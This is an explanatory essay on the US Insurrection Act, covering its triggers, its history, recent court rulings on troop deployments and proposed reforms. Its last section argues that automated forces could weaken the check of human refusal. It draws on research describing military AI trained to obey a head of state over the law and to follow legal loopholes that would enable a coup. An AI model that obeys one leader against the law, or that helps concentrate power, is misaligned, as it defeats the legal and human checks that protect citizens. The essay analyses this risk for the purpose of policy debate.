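# The Insurrection Act and Executive Control over AI-Enabled Armed Forces

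## What does the Insurrection Act allow, and how has it been used?

The Insurrection Act is a group of United States statutes that lets the president use the military inside the country, even over a state's objection. It makes up sections 251 to 255 of title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces. Congress assembled it from several laws passed between 1792 and 1874, though many people date it to 1807. Presidents have used it in about thirty crises, including the Civil War, railroad strikes, fights over school desegregation and city riots. Every deployment depended on people in uniform to carry out the order. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, could reduce that dependence, so the Act bears on who controls AI-enabled forces.

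### A ban and its main exception

The Constitution gives Congress the power to provide for calling out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions". The militia meant the citizen-soldiers of the states. Its organized form today is the National Guard, but *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) points out that the legal definition also includes a large share of able-bodied men. The president commands these forces once they are in federal service. But *The Insurrection Act* (Goitein and Nunn 2022), a statement to the House committee on the January 6 attack, argues that nothing in the Constitution expressly lets a president use troops at home without Congress. The Supreme Court has recognized an implied power to repel sudden attacks. Executive branch lawyers have claimed broader power, but no court has ruled on their claims.

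The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. A posse comitatus is the group of people a sheriff may summon to help enforce the law. In 1854 an attorney general advised that federal marshals could summon soldiers in this way, and after the Civil War the Army did a good deal of law enforcement in the South. *Calling Forth the Military*, by the military historians Rouland and Fearer (2020), recounts how Southern members of Congress pushed the ban through in response. Goitein and Nunn say more bluntly that the motive was to keep the Army from interfering with the establishment of Jim Crow, though they defend the principle behind the ban.

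The ban does not cover the Coast Guard, and it covers National Guard troops only after the president federalizes them, which takes them out of their governor's command. It also does not stop soldiers from doing disaster relief. Congress has written about two dozen exceptions, of which the Insurrection Act is the most important. The Act is older than the ban, so it began as an authorization and became an exception only in 1878, as an interview carried by the history site Bunk explains.

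### The four triggers

The Act takes up about a page in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 13—Insurrection* (2021), and small differences in its wording matter a lot. It contains four triggers, or conditions under which the president may deploy troops.

Section 251 applies when there is an insurrection against a state's government and the state legislature, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for federal help. The president may then send as much force as the president considers necessary. In practice the state decides whether an insurrection is under way, so this is the only trigger in the Act that depends on anyone outside the federal government.

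Section 252 lets the president deploy troops without a request from the state. It applies when unlawful "obstructions, combinations, or assemblages", or a rebellion against federal authority, make it "impracticable" to enforce federal law in a state through the ordinary course of judicial proceedings. The section begins "Whenever the President considers", so the president decides whether the facts meet these conditions, and it defines none of its terms.

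Section 253(1) also requires no request from the state. It applies to an insurrection, domestic violence, an unlawful combination or a conspiracy in a state. (Domestic violence here means disorder within a state, not violence in the home.) The disturbance must hinder state and federal law so badly that some part or class of the people loses a constitutional right, and the state authorities must be unable to protect that right, or must fail or refuse to do so.

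Section 253(2) covers the same list of disturbances but requires much less. It applies if the disturbance "opposes or obstructs" the carrying out of federal law or impedes justice under it, even if no one has lost a right, the state has not failed in any way, and the ordinary courts are working well. A legal commentary in Reason (2026) describes it as the Act's "broadest and most abuse-prone trigger".

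Section 253 lets the president choose the means of responding to a disturbance, "such measures as he considers necessary", but does not say that his opinion settles whether the disturbance meets the section's tests. The Reason commentary treats that omission as deliberate and concludes that judges should check. Goitein and Nunn are less reassured, because nothing in the section requires the president to justify his finding to anyone. The courts are still working out how much leeway a president gets.

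A hypothetical case shows how much the four triggers differ. Suppose two hundred unarmed protesters sit across the entrances of a federal immigration office for three days, keeping staff out. City police arrest some, but others take their places. The president wants to send soldiers, and the governor objects.

Section 251 does not apply. It requires a request from the state and an insurrection against the state government, but the governor has not asked for help and the protesters oppose a federal agency.

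Section 252 is harder to apply. Blocking a doorway probably counts as an unlawful obstruction. But federal marshals can make arrests, prosecutors can bring charges and a judge can order the protesters to leave. As long as those measures work, it is hard to argue that enforcement is impracticable. The president could reply that three days of blocked doors prove they don't work. The section's opening words give that reply real weight, and the governor's objection would not count against it.

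Section 253(1) is a poor fit because it requires that people have lost a constitutional right and that the state has failed to protect them. A missed appointment is probably not enough. The argument would be stronger if the blockade kept people from a hearing that the Constitution guarantees them, but a governor who turns down soldiers while sending police has not refused protection.

Whether the president may send soldiers to this building depends almost entirely on how one reads a single clause, section 253(2). Read literally, it easily covers the protesters, who have combined to do something unlawful and are obstructing an agency that carries out federal law. Goitein and Nunn say the literal reading would in theory let a president deploy the 82nd Airborne Division against two people plotting to intimidate a witness in a federal trial. They think that abuse is unlikely and worry more about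 a president who labels an unpermitted protest against an executive order an "unlawful combination". Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue that the drafting history puts substantial limits on the president's authority. On a narrow reading, a sit-in that the police can clear would presumably fall outside the Act.

### After the president decides

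Section 254 also requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home peaceably within a limited time. Under the 1792 law, the proclamation had to come before the troops were sent, but since 1795 a president has been able to do both at once. Occasionally the threat of troops is enough, as in 1831, when a dispute on the Arkansas border ended without a deployment.

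After that, the Act requires almost no procedure. It sets no time limit on a deployment, and the president does not need Congress's approval or have to report to it. Protect Democracy's *The Insurrection Act, explained* lists the lack of a time limit and of a role for Congress among its reasons to rewrite the law. Congress could pass a law ending a particular deployment, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

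Invoking the Act allows soldiers to help enforce the law, while the courts stay open and the governor stays in office. This differs from martial law, a term that has no settled legal definition but generally means that the military takes over the work of civilian government. States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act* emphasizes that troops deployed under the Act must still obey all other laws. A soldier who searches a house, for example, must still satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

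Section 253 makes this somewhat less clear, because it lets the president use "any other means" besides the militia and the armed forces and puts no limit on the measures. Goitein and Nunn call that a "blank check" and fear that it could make martial law look legal, or a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. Yet the summary of Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, describes the Act as "not a blank check". The two descriptions are compatible because the Act itself restricts almost nothing that troops may do once they arrive, but the Constitution and other statutes do restrict them.

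### How Congress built the text

Congress began cautiously, with a 1792 law that lasted only about three years. It let the president call out state militias but did not mention regular soldiers. Before using the militia to enforce federal law, the president needed a Supreme Court justice or a federal district judge to certify that ordinary enforcement was not enough. The president could bring in militia from other states only if the affected state's own militia was unable or unwilling to act and Congress was out of session. That deployment ended thirty days into the next session unless Congress extended it.

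George Washington followed these steps in 1794 against the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising in western Pennsylvania over a federal tax on liquor. He obtained the certificate, gave the rebels until September 1 to disperse, and assembled 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania and three other states. The rebels dispersed as the army marched west.

Nearly every later change loosened the terms. In 1795 Congress made the power permanent and dropped the requirement for a judge's certificate. In 1807 it added the regular Army and Navy to the forces available, in a bill that Thomas Jefferson drafted amid Spanish border incursions and suspicions about his former vice president, Aaron Burr. In 1861, during the Civil War, Congress added rebellion against the United States as a ground for action. It also made the president's own opinion the test of whether ordinary enforcement had become impracticable, and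 extended the thirty-day limit to sixty days. The 1871 law that Congress passed to fight the Ku Klux Klan supplied what is now section 253. Congress dropped the time limit when it combined these laws into one code in 1874. Critics now object to the absence of both the judge's certificate and the time limit.

In 1956, while reorganizing its military statutes, Congress split the 1871 provision into the two numbered clauses of today's section 253. This seemingly clerical change may have mattered a good deal. Goitein and Nunn say that it changed the provision's meaning, and that the legislative record is too thin to show whether anyone intended it to.

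In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress broadened section 253 to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and required the president to notify Congress while using the power. All fifty governors objected. In January 2008 Congress restored the older wording, removing both the new grounds for deployment and the duty to notify.

### The record

Goitein and Nunn count forty proclamations under the Act, issued during thirty crises. Presidents sometimes issued several in one crisis, as Lyndon Johnson did in April 1968 for Washington, Chicago and Baltimore after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Some lists also include Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831 and the Army's expulsion of protesting veterans from Washington in 1932, though no president invoked the Act in either case.

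The figure of thirty also understates how often soldiers have policed Americans. Rouland and Fearer report that presidents called out the military over labor disputes and race riots more than 125 times between the Civil War and the Second World War. Often a president moved troops close to the trouble without any formal legal step, and their presence restored order.

Presidents have formally invoked the Act for different purposes. Thomas Jefferson invoked it in 1808 against people defying the trade embargo around Lake Champlain. Abraham Lincoln's Civil War invocation stayed in force for more than five years, the longest of any. Grover Cleveland twice used the Act to protect Chinese immigrants in Washington Territory from white mobs.

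**Grant and the Klan, 1871.** The Klan and similar groups were terrorizing people across the South, and state governments could not or would not stop them. The 1871 law let President Ulysses Grant use troops without a state's request. Army units were already stationed throughout the region, so the law mainly added to Grant's authority rather than his manpower. That October, Grant also suspended habeas corpus under a separate section that has since expired. Today's Insurrection Act does not grant that power. The federal campaign suppressed the first Klan. Grant kept invoking the Act through the 1870s to protect Reconstruction governments from armed white supremacists, but that effort ultimately failed.

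**The Pullman strike, 1894.** About 250,000 rail workers in 27 states stopped most of the railroads west of Detroit. President Cleveland demanded that the strikers stop interfering with trains that carried the mail. When they refused, he sent thousands of marshals and 12,000 soldiers. The strike collapsed, and the next year the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the government's power to clear the tracks. Goitein and Nunn find that every president who used the Act in labor disputes in this era sided with the employers, except Woodrow Wilson in the Colorado coalfields in 1914.

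In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's police and National Guard to keep Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, defying a federal court order that the city's schools admit them. On September 23 Dwight Eisenhower ordered everyone obstructing the court's orders to disperse. The next day he authorized the Defense Department to federalize the Arkansas Guard and to use regular troops. Five rifle companies of the 101st Airborne Division went to the city, where soldiers escorted nine students into the school. Because the Guard was now under federal control, the governor could no longer use it to block the students. He responded by closing the city's high schools for the following year. In 1962 John Kennedy needed a combined force of nearly 30,000 to enroll one Black student at the University of Mississippi.

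Eisenhower's use of troops at Little Rock and Cleveland's in the Pullman strike had very different purposes, but the statute barely distinguishes between them. Eisenhower faced people obstructing a court order and Cleveland faced people obstructing the mail, and the Act treats both as obstruction of federal law. A version too narrow for Cleveland might easily have been too narrow for Eisenhower. That is a problem for anyone who wants the Act to allow deployments like Little Rock but not Pullman, and it may help explain why Congress has left the wording so loose.

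Riots broke out in Los Angeles in 1992 after a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. California mobilized nearly 10,000 of its National Guard troops, and when they could not restore order, Governor Pete Wilson asked for federal help. President George H. W. Bush sent 2,000 soldiers from the 7th Infantry Division and 1,500 Marines to support the police. At one point a police officer called "Cover me" to a group of Marines, meaning that they should stand ready. The Marines took it as a request for covering fire and fired many rounds into a house full of civilians.

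Presidents have often deployed troops at a governor's request, as in Los Angeles. According to PBS's *What is the Insurrection Act*, no president has deployed troops under the Act without a governor's consent since 1965, when Johnson sent them to protect civil rights marchers going from Selma to Montgomery. Newsday reported in January 2026 that presidents who acted without a local request were usually enforcing rights that state or local governments had threatened or left unprotected. The deployment during the Pullman strike was an exception.

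As of early December 2026, the Act was last invoked in Los Angeles in 1992. Donald Trump threatened to use it in Minnesota in January 2026, but the 2025 National Guard deployments relied on section 12406, a separate and little-known statute. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (Braver 2026) still treated an invocation in November as something courts might have to face.

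## Who can stop a president who invokes the Act?

### The courts

A governor who objects to a deployment would probably sue, and the government's lawyers would probably cite Martin v. Mott (1827). During the War of 1812, a militiaman named Jacob Mott ignored the president's call to muster. A court-martial fined him, and a deputy marshal named Martin took his mare to cover the fine. Mott sued to get the mare back, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the authority to decide whether an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that the president's decision binds everyone else.

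Story was interpreting the militia law of 1795, from which the Insurrection Act descends. Read as broadly as possible, his sentence bars judges from asking whether an insurrection exists, and the Trump administration's lawyers read it that way in 2025. Croner (2026), in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*, thinks they read far too much into it. Story was worried about discipline, because an army cannot function if every private decides for himself whether the country is under attack. Nobody in the case disputed that Britain had invaded. Judges cite a later decision, Luther v. Borden (1849), in support, but that case arose from a contest between rival governments in Rhode Island, and the president never called out the militia there.

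Judges had to choose between these readings in 2025, though under a different statute. Section 12406 lets the president federalize the Guard in an invasion, in a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump used it in June 2025 to take over 4,000 California Guard troops after protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles, and later tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. Within a week of the Los Angeles order, District Judge Charles Breyer ruled it illegal. A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the deployment continue while the case went on.

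The appeals judges ruled that courts have some say, but the test they set is easy for a president to meet. According to the staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a court checks only that his view of the facts and the law is "colorable", meaning plausible on its face, and falls within a "range of honest judgment". In October 2025 the full court declined to rehear the Los Angeles case. Judge Gould dissented, writing that his colleagues had "abdicated" their responsibility to enforce the limits Congress sets, as Law & Crime reported.

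The Seventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Illinois, drew a more useful distinction that same month. As Croner explains, it gave the president a great deal of deference on what was happening in the streets but none on what the statute means. Whether protesters threw rocks at federal officers is a question of fact, but judges decide for themselves whether rock-throwing amounts to a "rebellion," because that is a question of law. The court also limited Mott to its setting, since Story had objected to militiamen second-guessing the president and the question here was whether courts could.

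When the government took the Illinois case to the Supreme Court, the justices asked for extra briefs on the meaning of "regular forces", which the parties had not argued there. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), decided on December 23, the majority concluded that the words likely mean the regular military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, the president must be unable to enforce the law with the Army before he can call the Guard. That test makes sense only where the Army could legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. The government had not identified an exception that applied, and it lost 6-3, though Just Security counts only five justices behind the majority opinion. The sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

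The obvious exception for the government to cite was the Insurrection Act, but Trump had not invoked it. Kavanaugh read the majority opinion as not addressing the president's authority under the Act. The majority declined to say whether courts may review a president's findings under section 12406 "or any other statute". Kavanaugh predicted that presidents might now use regular troops more and the Guard less. Trump lost the case, but nothing in the ruling would stop him from invoking the Act, and it gives a president who wants troops in a city a new reason to invoke it.

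The Ninth Circuit issued its fuller decision on the Los Angeles deployment on October 23, 2026, months after it had ended. A split panel upheld the injunction, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, quotes the panel's finding that calling the protests a rebellion was not a colorable assessment within the "range of honest judgment".

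Two law professors who welcomed the ruling disagree about how much deference it gives presidents. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, says it gives them only limited deference, and he approves of its restrictive definition of rebellion. Braver objects that the court called its own standard "highly deferential". Braver's description seems more accurate, because the test is the one from June 2025 and the government failed it because its evidence of a rebellion was so weak.

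A court that applied the same test to the Insurrection Act would at least look at the evidence. But the president would not need a rebellion, because section 253(2) requires only that people obstruct federal law. The Act also makes it legal for troops to do police work, so invoking it would defeat another claim that California won in September 2025, when Breyer ruled that troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by doing such work.

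### One word in section 252

Braver (2026), in *Deference Due?*, argues that the president usually does not deserve this much deference under the Act. On this argument, judges should defer only under section 252, because only that section makes what the president "considers" the test of whether a trigger is met. Elsewhere the Act uses the word for the choice and scale of force, which the president decides after a trigger has been met.

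The history fits this reading. In 1792 Congress rejected deferential wording for the first version of the law. In 1861 it added such wording to what is now section 252, to settle whether Lincoln could use force against the seceding states, but it left the wording out of the two triggers it created in 1871. The Act's structure also supports this reading. Section 251 requires a state to ask for help and section 252 presupposes a court proceeding, but section 253 doesn't require any other institution to act before the president deploys troops.

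Reason's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* quotes Braver as saying that even section 252 requires an actual injunction, warrant or similar process to enforce, unless the courts have truly collapsed. He adds that courts can defer to a president without giving up their power to rule against him. In 2025, two district judges deferred to the president over Chicago and Portland and still ruled against him.

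Mott is a problem for Braver's argument. The 1795 law let the president call out as many militiamen "as he may judge necessary" to repel an invasion, but it did not use similar words about whether there was an invasion. Story still deferred to the president on that question, even though the law followed the same pattern Braver finds in section 253. A judge who agreed with Braver would have to limit Mott to cases about disobedient soldiers, as the Seventh Circuit did, or hold that Congress changed the rules in 1861.

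Persuading judges not to defer to the president might also make little difference when a disturbance is real but minor. A judge who gave the president no deference and found every fact for herself would still find that the two hundred protesters were blocking the doors of the immigration office, and on a literal reading of section 253(2) that is enough for the president to win. Deference matters a great deal when a president invents or inflates a disturbance, but this case would depend on what "opposes or obstructs" means.

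This makes Braver and Desai's argument for a narrow reading of the Act at least as important as the argument about deference. No court has yet had to decide whether they are right. Judges have good reason to be cautious about adopting that reading, since the Act's literal words favor the president and Congress has left them in place for a century and a half.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thinks presidential power in this area is very wide. He argued in an October 2025 essay that Trump "holds the legal cards", and Kavanaugh quoted the essay in his opinion. Goldsmith argued there that a president has an inherent "protective power" to defend federal personnel, property and functions, and can send regular troops for that purpose without using section 12406. Presidents have often done so. The extent of the power is unsettled.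 *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, published in Executive Functions, the newsletter where Goldsmith writes, calls the Insurrection Act a "seemingly stronger option" for Trump.

There is a practical case for leaving presidents this much room. Kavanaugh imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away to help. A president facing that emergency should not have to wait for a hearing. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by Clarence Thomas, made a related point about the ordinary meaning of "unable". A lawyer who has to argue elsewhere is "unable" to start a trial that day, even though she could physically be there. By the same logic, a president is unable to enforce the law if doing so would mean pulling every federal agent off other work.

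Judicial review does not have to delay the first response, because judges can rule after the troops have gone in. Los Angeles suggests that review may instead come too late. About 300 troops were still under federal control in December 2025, when Breyer ordered Trump to return them to state control, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025). Some had gone on to Oregon. The appeals court ruled against Trump's original order sixteen months after he gave it. In Illinois, by contrast, the bar on deployment stayed in force through both appeals. A governor who eventually wins can still have soldiers on the streets for half a year if the first judge's order does not stay in force during the appeal.

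A few limits do not depend on deference. In June 2026, Croner feared that Trump would invoke the Act to put forces at polling stations during the midterms. Orpett (2026), in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban*, answered that Congress has restricted deployments to election sites even when a broader power to deploy might apply. Trump did not invoke the Act before the election, so no court had to decide whether the restriction would hold.

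### Officials and soldiers

When judges protect their own role in reviewing the president's decision by confining Mott to disobedient militiamen, they make the case apply more clearly to people in uniform, since Justice Story said that soldiers may not judge the president's reasons.

Senior officials have more room to resist. On June 1, 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump threatened to send the military into cities that did not restore order. According to *A Sacred Oath*, the 2022 memoir by his defense secretary, Mark Esper, Trump also asked whether soldiers could just shoot protesters in the legs. The Pentagon moved about 1,600 active-duty soldiers to bases around Washington. On June 3, Esper told reporters that he did not support invoking the Act and that active-duty troops should enforce the law only as a last resort. General Mark Milley, the chairman of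 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also opposed using the Act, and Trump never invoked it.

Neither man could have vetoed the order. The chairman advises the president and commands no troops. The defense secretary is in the chain of command, but the president can fire the secretary at will, as Trump did with Esper that November. Their opposition probably worked because overruling them in public would have hurt Trump politically. A president who expects that sort of resistance can choose a different secretary.

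The next serious threat came in January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis and protests spread. On January 15 Trump threatened to invoke the Act in Minnesota. He said the next day that he saw no reason to use it right then, but the Army still put about 1,500 soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska on standby. Trump never gave the order to deploy under the Act. It isn't clear why, so the episode is weak evidence that anyone restrained him.

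Soldiers have a narrow duty to refuse unlawful orders. A soldier cannot use an order as a defense if she knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. An order to fire on peaceful, unarmed protesters would be clearly unlawful. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the military's rulebook for criminal trials, courts are to infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. A soldier who disobeys an order does so at her own risk, and a military judge decides afterwards whether it was lawful.

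In 1995, Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, partly because he thought the deployment itself was illegal. A court-martial convicted him. In 2001, the military's highest court upheld the conviction and treated the legality of the deployment as a political question that it would not decide.

A private whose unit is ordered to the blocked immigration office can hardly call the order patently illegal. The president has issued a proclamation, her commander has passed on the order, and government lawyers have presumably advised that section 253(2) applies, though law professors disagree about whether that advice is right. If someone later tells her to shoot into the crowd, she can and must refuse. The duty to refuse patently illegal orders therefore restrains what soldiers do after they arrive much more than it stops a president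 from sending them.

A commander who is unsure whether an order is legal would normally ask a military lawyer. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. That November, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders, and Trump accused them of sedition. Both events probably made it harder for a junior officer to question an order, though neither changed the law.

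Prosecution is also a greater threat to officers than to the president. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. This immunity does not cover subordinates, so a colonel could go to prison for carrying out a criminal order that the president could not be prosecuted for giving. That risk ought to make the colonel careful, but the president can pardon him for any federal crime, including a military one, and could tell him beforehand that a pardon is coming. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, although federal officers have a strong defense in state cases if they reasonably believed they were doing their duty.

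### Congress

Congress could settle many of these questions by rewriting the Act. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review to replace authorities that she considers outdated and open to abuse. Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference*, goes further than other reformers and proposes repealing the obstruction trigger, ending judicial deference and limiting the protective power. Without that last limit, a president who could no longer use the Act against a sit-in might instead send troops to "protect" the building.

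Earlier proposals overlap a good deal. The Center for American Progress' *4 Ways Congress Can Amend the Insurrection Act* called for more constraints on using the military at home. In 2024 a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute recommended allowing deployments only when violence overwhelms the civilian authorities, and ending them after a set period unless Congress approves more time. Goldsmith, who co-chaired the group, evidently believes that the president has most of the power and that Congress should take some of it away. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a reform bill in June 2025, but it has not become law.

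A thirty-day limit would have forced Congress to vote in July 2025 on the Los Angeles deployment, which instead continued into the winter. It would not have kept the troops from arriving that June. Repealing section 253(2) would remove the easiest legal ground for sending soldiers to the immigration office.

Repeal probably would not have stopped Eisenhower at Little Rock. He was enforcing a federal court order, and the state was denying Black students a constitutional right, so section 252 or 253(1) would have been enough. But Cleveland had a court order too, since federal judges issued an injunction against the Pullman strikers the day before he ordered troops to Chicago. Repeal would prevent deployments based on neither a court order nor the denial of a constitutional right, but presidents could still break a strike with the help of a friendly judge.

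Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so reform bills should at least get hearings. Passing one is much harder, because most bills need sixty votes to get through the Senate and Trump would almost certainly veto a law that limits his own power. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

If Congress limits the Act, it will most likely do so through the annual defense authorization bill, which it used to broaden the Act in 2006 and to undo that change in January 2008. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him within days. Overriding a veto of limits on the Act would still take many Republican votes. Reformers might win those votes more easily if the limits took effect after Trump's term ends in January 2029, because neither party knows who will be president then.

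## Why would automated forces make the Act more dangerous?

A president who invokes the Act still has to find people to carry out the order. Congress had no reason to write this limit into the law in 1792 or 1871, when every army consisted of people. The argument that automation makes the Act more dangerous starts there, and it is short:

1. A ruler who wants to use force on a large scale needs many people to apply it.
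2. Some of those people will refuse, stall or talk to a reporter, and the ruler knows this beforehand.
3. AI systems that take their place may do none of these things.
4. The Act leaves the president so much choice that the reluctance of soldiers does part of the work of limiting it.

If all this is right, a president gains power under the Act as the armed forces automate, even if Congress doesn't amend it. Hardly anyone disputes that rulers have needed soldiers, but people disagree about how much soldiers' refusals have mattered and whether machines would refuse too.

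### Loyal machines and broad laws

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought. They worry about singular loyalty, where AI systems obey one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution they serve. They don't expect this to happen by default, because military AI would attract a lot of scrutiny, but they describe a fairly ordinary way it could happen. During a confrontation with a rival power, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

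Davidson and colleagues call this a flawed command structure. It is plausible partly because the head of state's demand for obedience is mostly legitimate, since soldiers are supposed to obey him too. The alternative is a machine that sometimes refuses orders that a commander insists are legal, and officers may not want to trust a machine with that judgment.

A coup would not require the whole army to be automated. Davidson and colleagues note that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win if everyone else stays out of the way because they fear bloodshed, are confused or believe the coup has already succeeded. These cases are a weak guide to the United States, because coups have been rare in mature democracies. But the Act would give other units one more reason to stay out. An officer who would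 move against mutineers has no obvious right to interfere with a deployment the president has ordered under a statute.

In a footnote relevant to the Act, they suggest that people may not trust AI to follow the spirit of the law, and so may train it to follow the letter. A leader could then justify a coup with a legal loophole "which human military personnel wouldn't have taken seriously", and use a powerful AI adviser to search for arguments that the machines would accept.

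The paper never mentions the Insurrection Act, but the footnote fits it closely. A president could easily find a legal basis for deploying troops, because section 253(2) already covers almost any group that unlawfully obstructs federal law. Most officers would balk at sending paratroopers after two people who plan to intimidate a witness, but a machine that follows the letter of the law might do it.

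Writing on AI and concentrated power that names the Act is hard to find. One work that comes close is *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture by law professor Alan Rozenshtein published by the Institute for Law & AI. Rozenshtein argues that AI will expand presidential power with tools that exist now or will within a few years. He imagines the president invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act after a foreign attack on the power grid, but he does not mention the Insurrection Act.

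His first concern is that emergencies will stop ending. Courts usually defer to presidents in a crisis, and in his view the main restraint has been that crises pass. AI could let adversaries threaten the country all the time, and the surveillance a president set up for one attack would still be running when the next one came. His second concern is that AI could make existing laws much more severe by detecting every violation. Congress wrote harsh laws on the assumption that officials would never have time to enforce them all. He also worries that civil servants, who can now stall an order or quietly misread it, would have less room to do so if AI checked their work against the president's preferences.

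The point about enforcement applies to the Act better than the point about emergencies, because the Act has no time limit and doesn't require a declared emergency. Congress has tolerated section 253(2) for a century and a half, perhaps partly because sending troops is slow, expensive and unpopular. Machines could make it faster, cheaper and less unpopular. Automated surveillance might also provide grounds for invoking the Act. A system that monitors every protest in the country will find someone obstructing a federal officer on almost any day, and that record would help the president persuade a court that his claim is at least "colorable".

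### How much has refusal mattered?

Davidson and colleagues cite several examples of people refusing orders, including the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Richard Nixon. The example is mixed because the resignations hurt Nixon badly but did not prevent the firing, which the next official in line carried out that same evening.

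South Korea offers better evidence. Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get inside. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order from his superior and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the building. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said that he ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians. Yoon disputed these accounts. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law,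 and Yoon agreed before dawn to lift it.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits the commanders who refused with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. That seems fair, but citizens also stood in the soldiers' way, and Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' halfhearted performance. The soldiers did still go to the Assembly. The important refusals came near the end, when the orders had become flagrant, and they gave the lawmakers a little time.

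A short delay was enough because the Assembly could end martial law with one vote. Congress can't end a deployment under the Insurrection Act that easily, so American officers who stalled in the same way would mostly be giving a judge time to act.

Soldiers have also obeyed many orders they might have refused. Twelve thousand of them helped break the Pullman strike. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The army jailed him and sent the troops anyway, and they killed hundreds of people at least.

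But counting refusals understates their effect, because rulers anticipate them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that if a government antagonizes its security forces too much, or the part of the population they come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, describes this fear as one reason for totalitarian regimes to want autonomous forces. A president who shares this fear never gives the order, so there is no refusal to record. This argument is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody can count the orders that presidents decided not to give.

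Refusal is also not always good. At Little Rock, Eisenhower needed every paratrooper, including any who sympathized with the mob, to protect nine Black students. Obedient machines would have served him well. The record supports only the fairly modest claim that soldiers are an unreliable check and work best against orders that are obviously wrong.

### A disputed election, with soldiers and with machines

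Suppose a president narrowly loses one state, and with it reelection, and says the count was crooked. On the December day when federal law requires the state's electors to cast their votes, crowds from both sides fill the square outside the state capitol and block its doors. State police are slowly clearing a path, and the governor wants no help. The president proclaims that the crowd is obstructing federal election law, cites section 253(2) and orders 600 soldiers to take over the square and the doors. He plans to order them, once they hold the building, to keep his opponent's electors out until the day is over.

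On a literal reading of section 253(2), the order to clear the square is probably lawful. The order to keep out the electors is not, but the president can't give it until he has troops at the doors. With human troops, people can object at six points.

1. A government lawyer has to advise that section 253(2) applies. She could refuse, and Hodge and Ghaith (2026) would support her, since they argue that using insurrection powers against people who protest government actions is largely unprecedented and unlawful. But Dehn (2022), in *The Good Officer*, complains that political appointees at the Justice Department tend to write opinions that give presidents legal cover. Someone will probably sign.
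2. The defense secretary can refuse to pass on the order. The president can fire him, but then has to find an official who will do it, and the electors meet that day.
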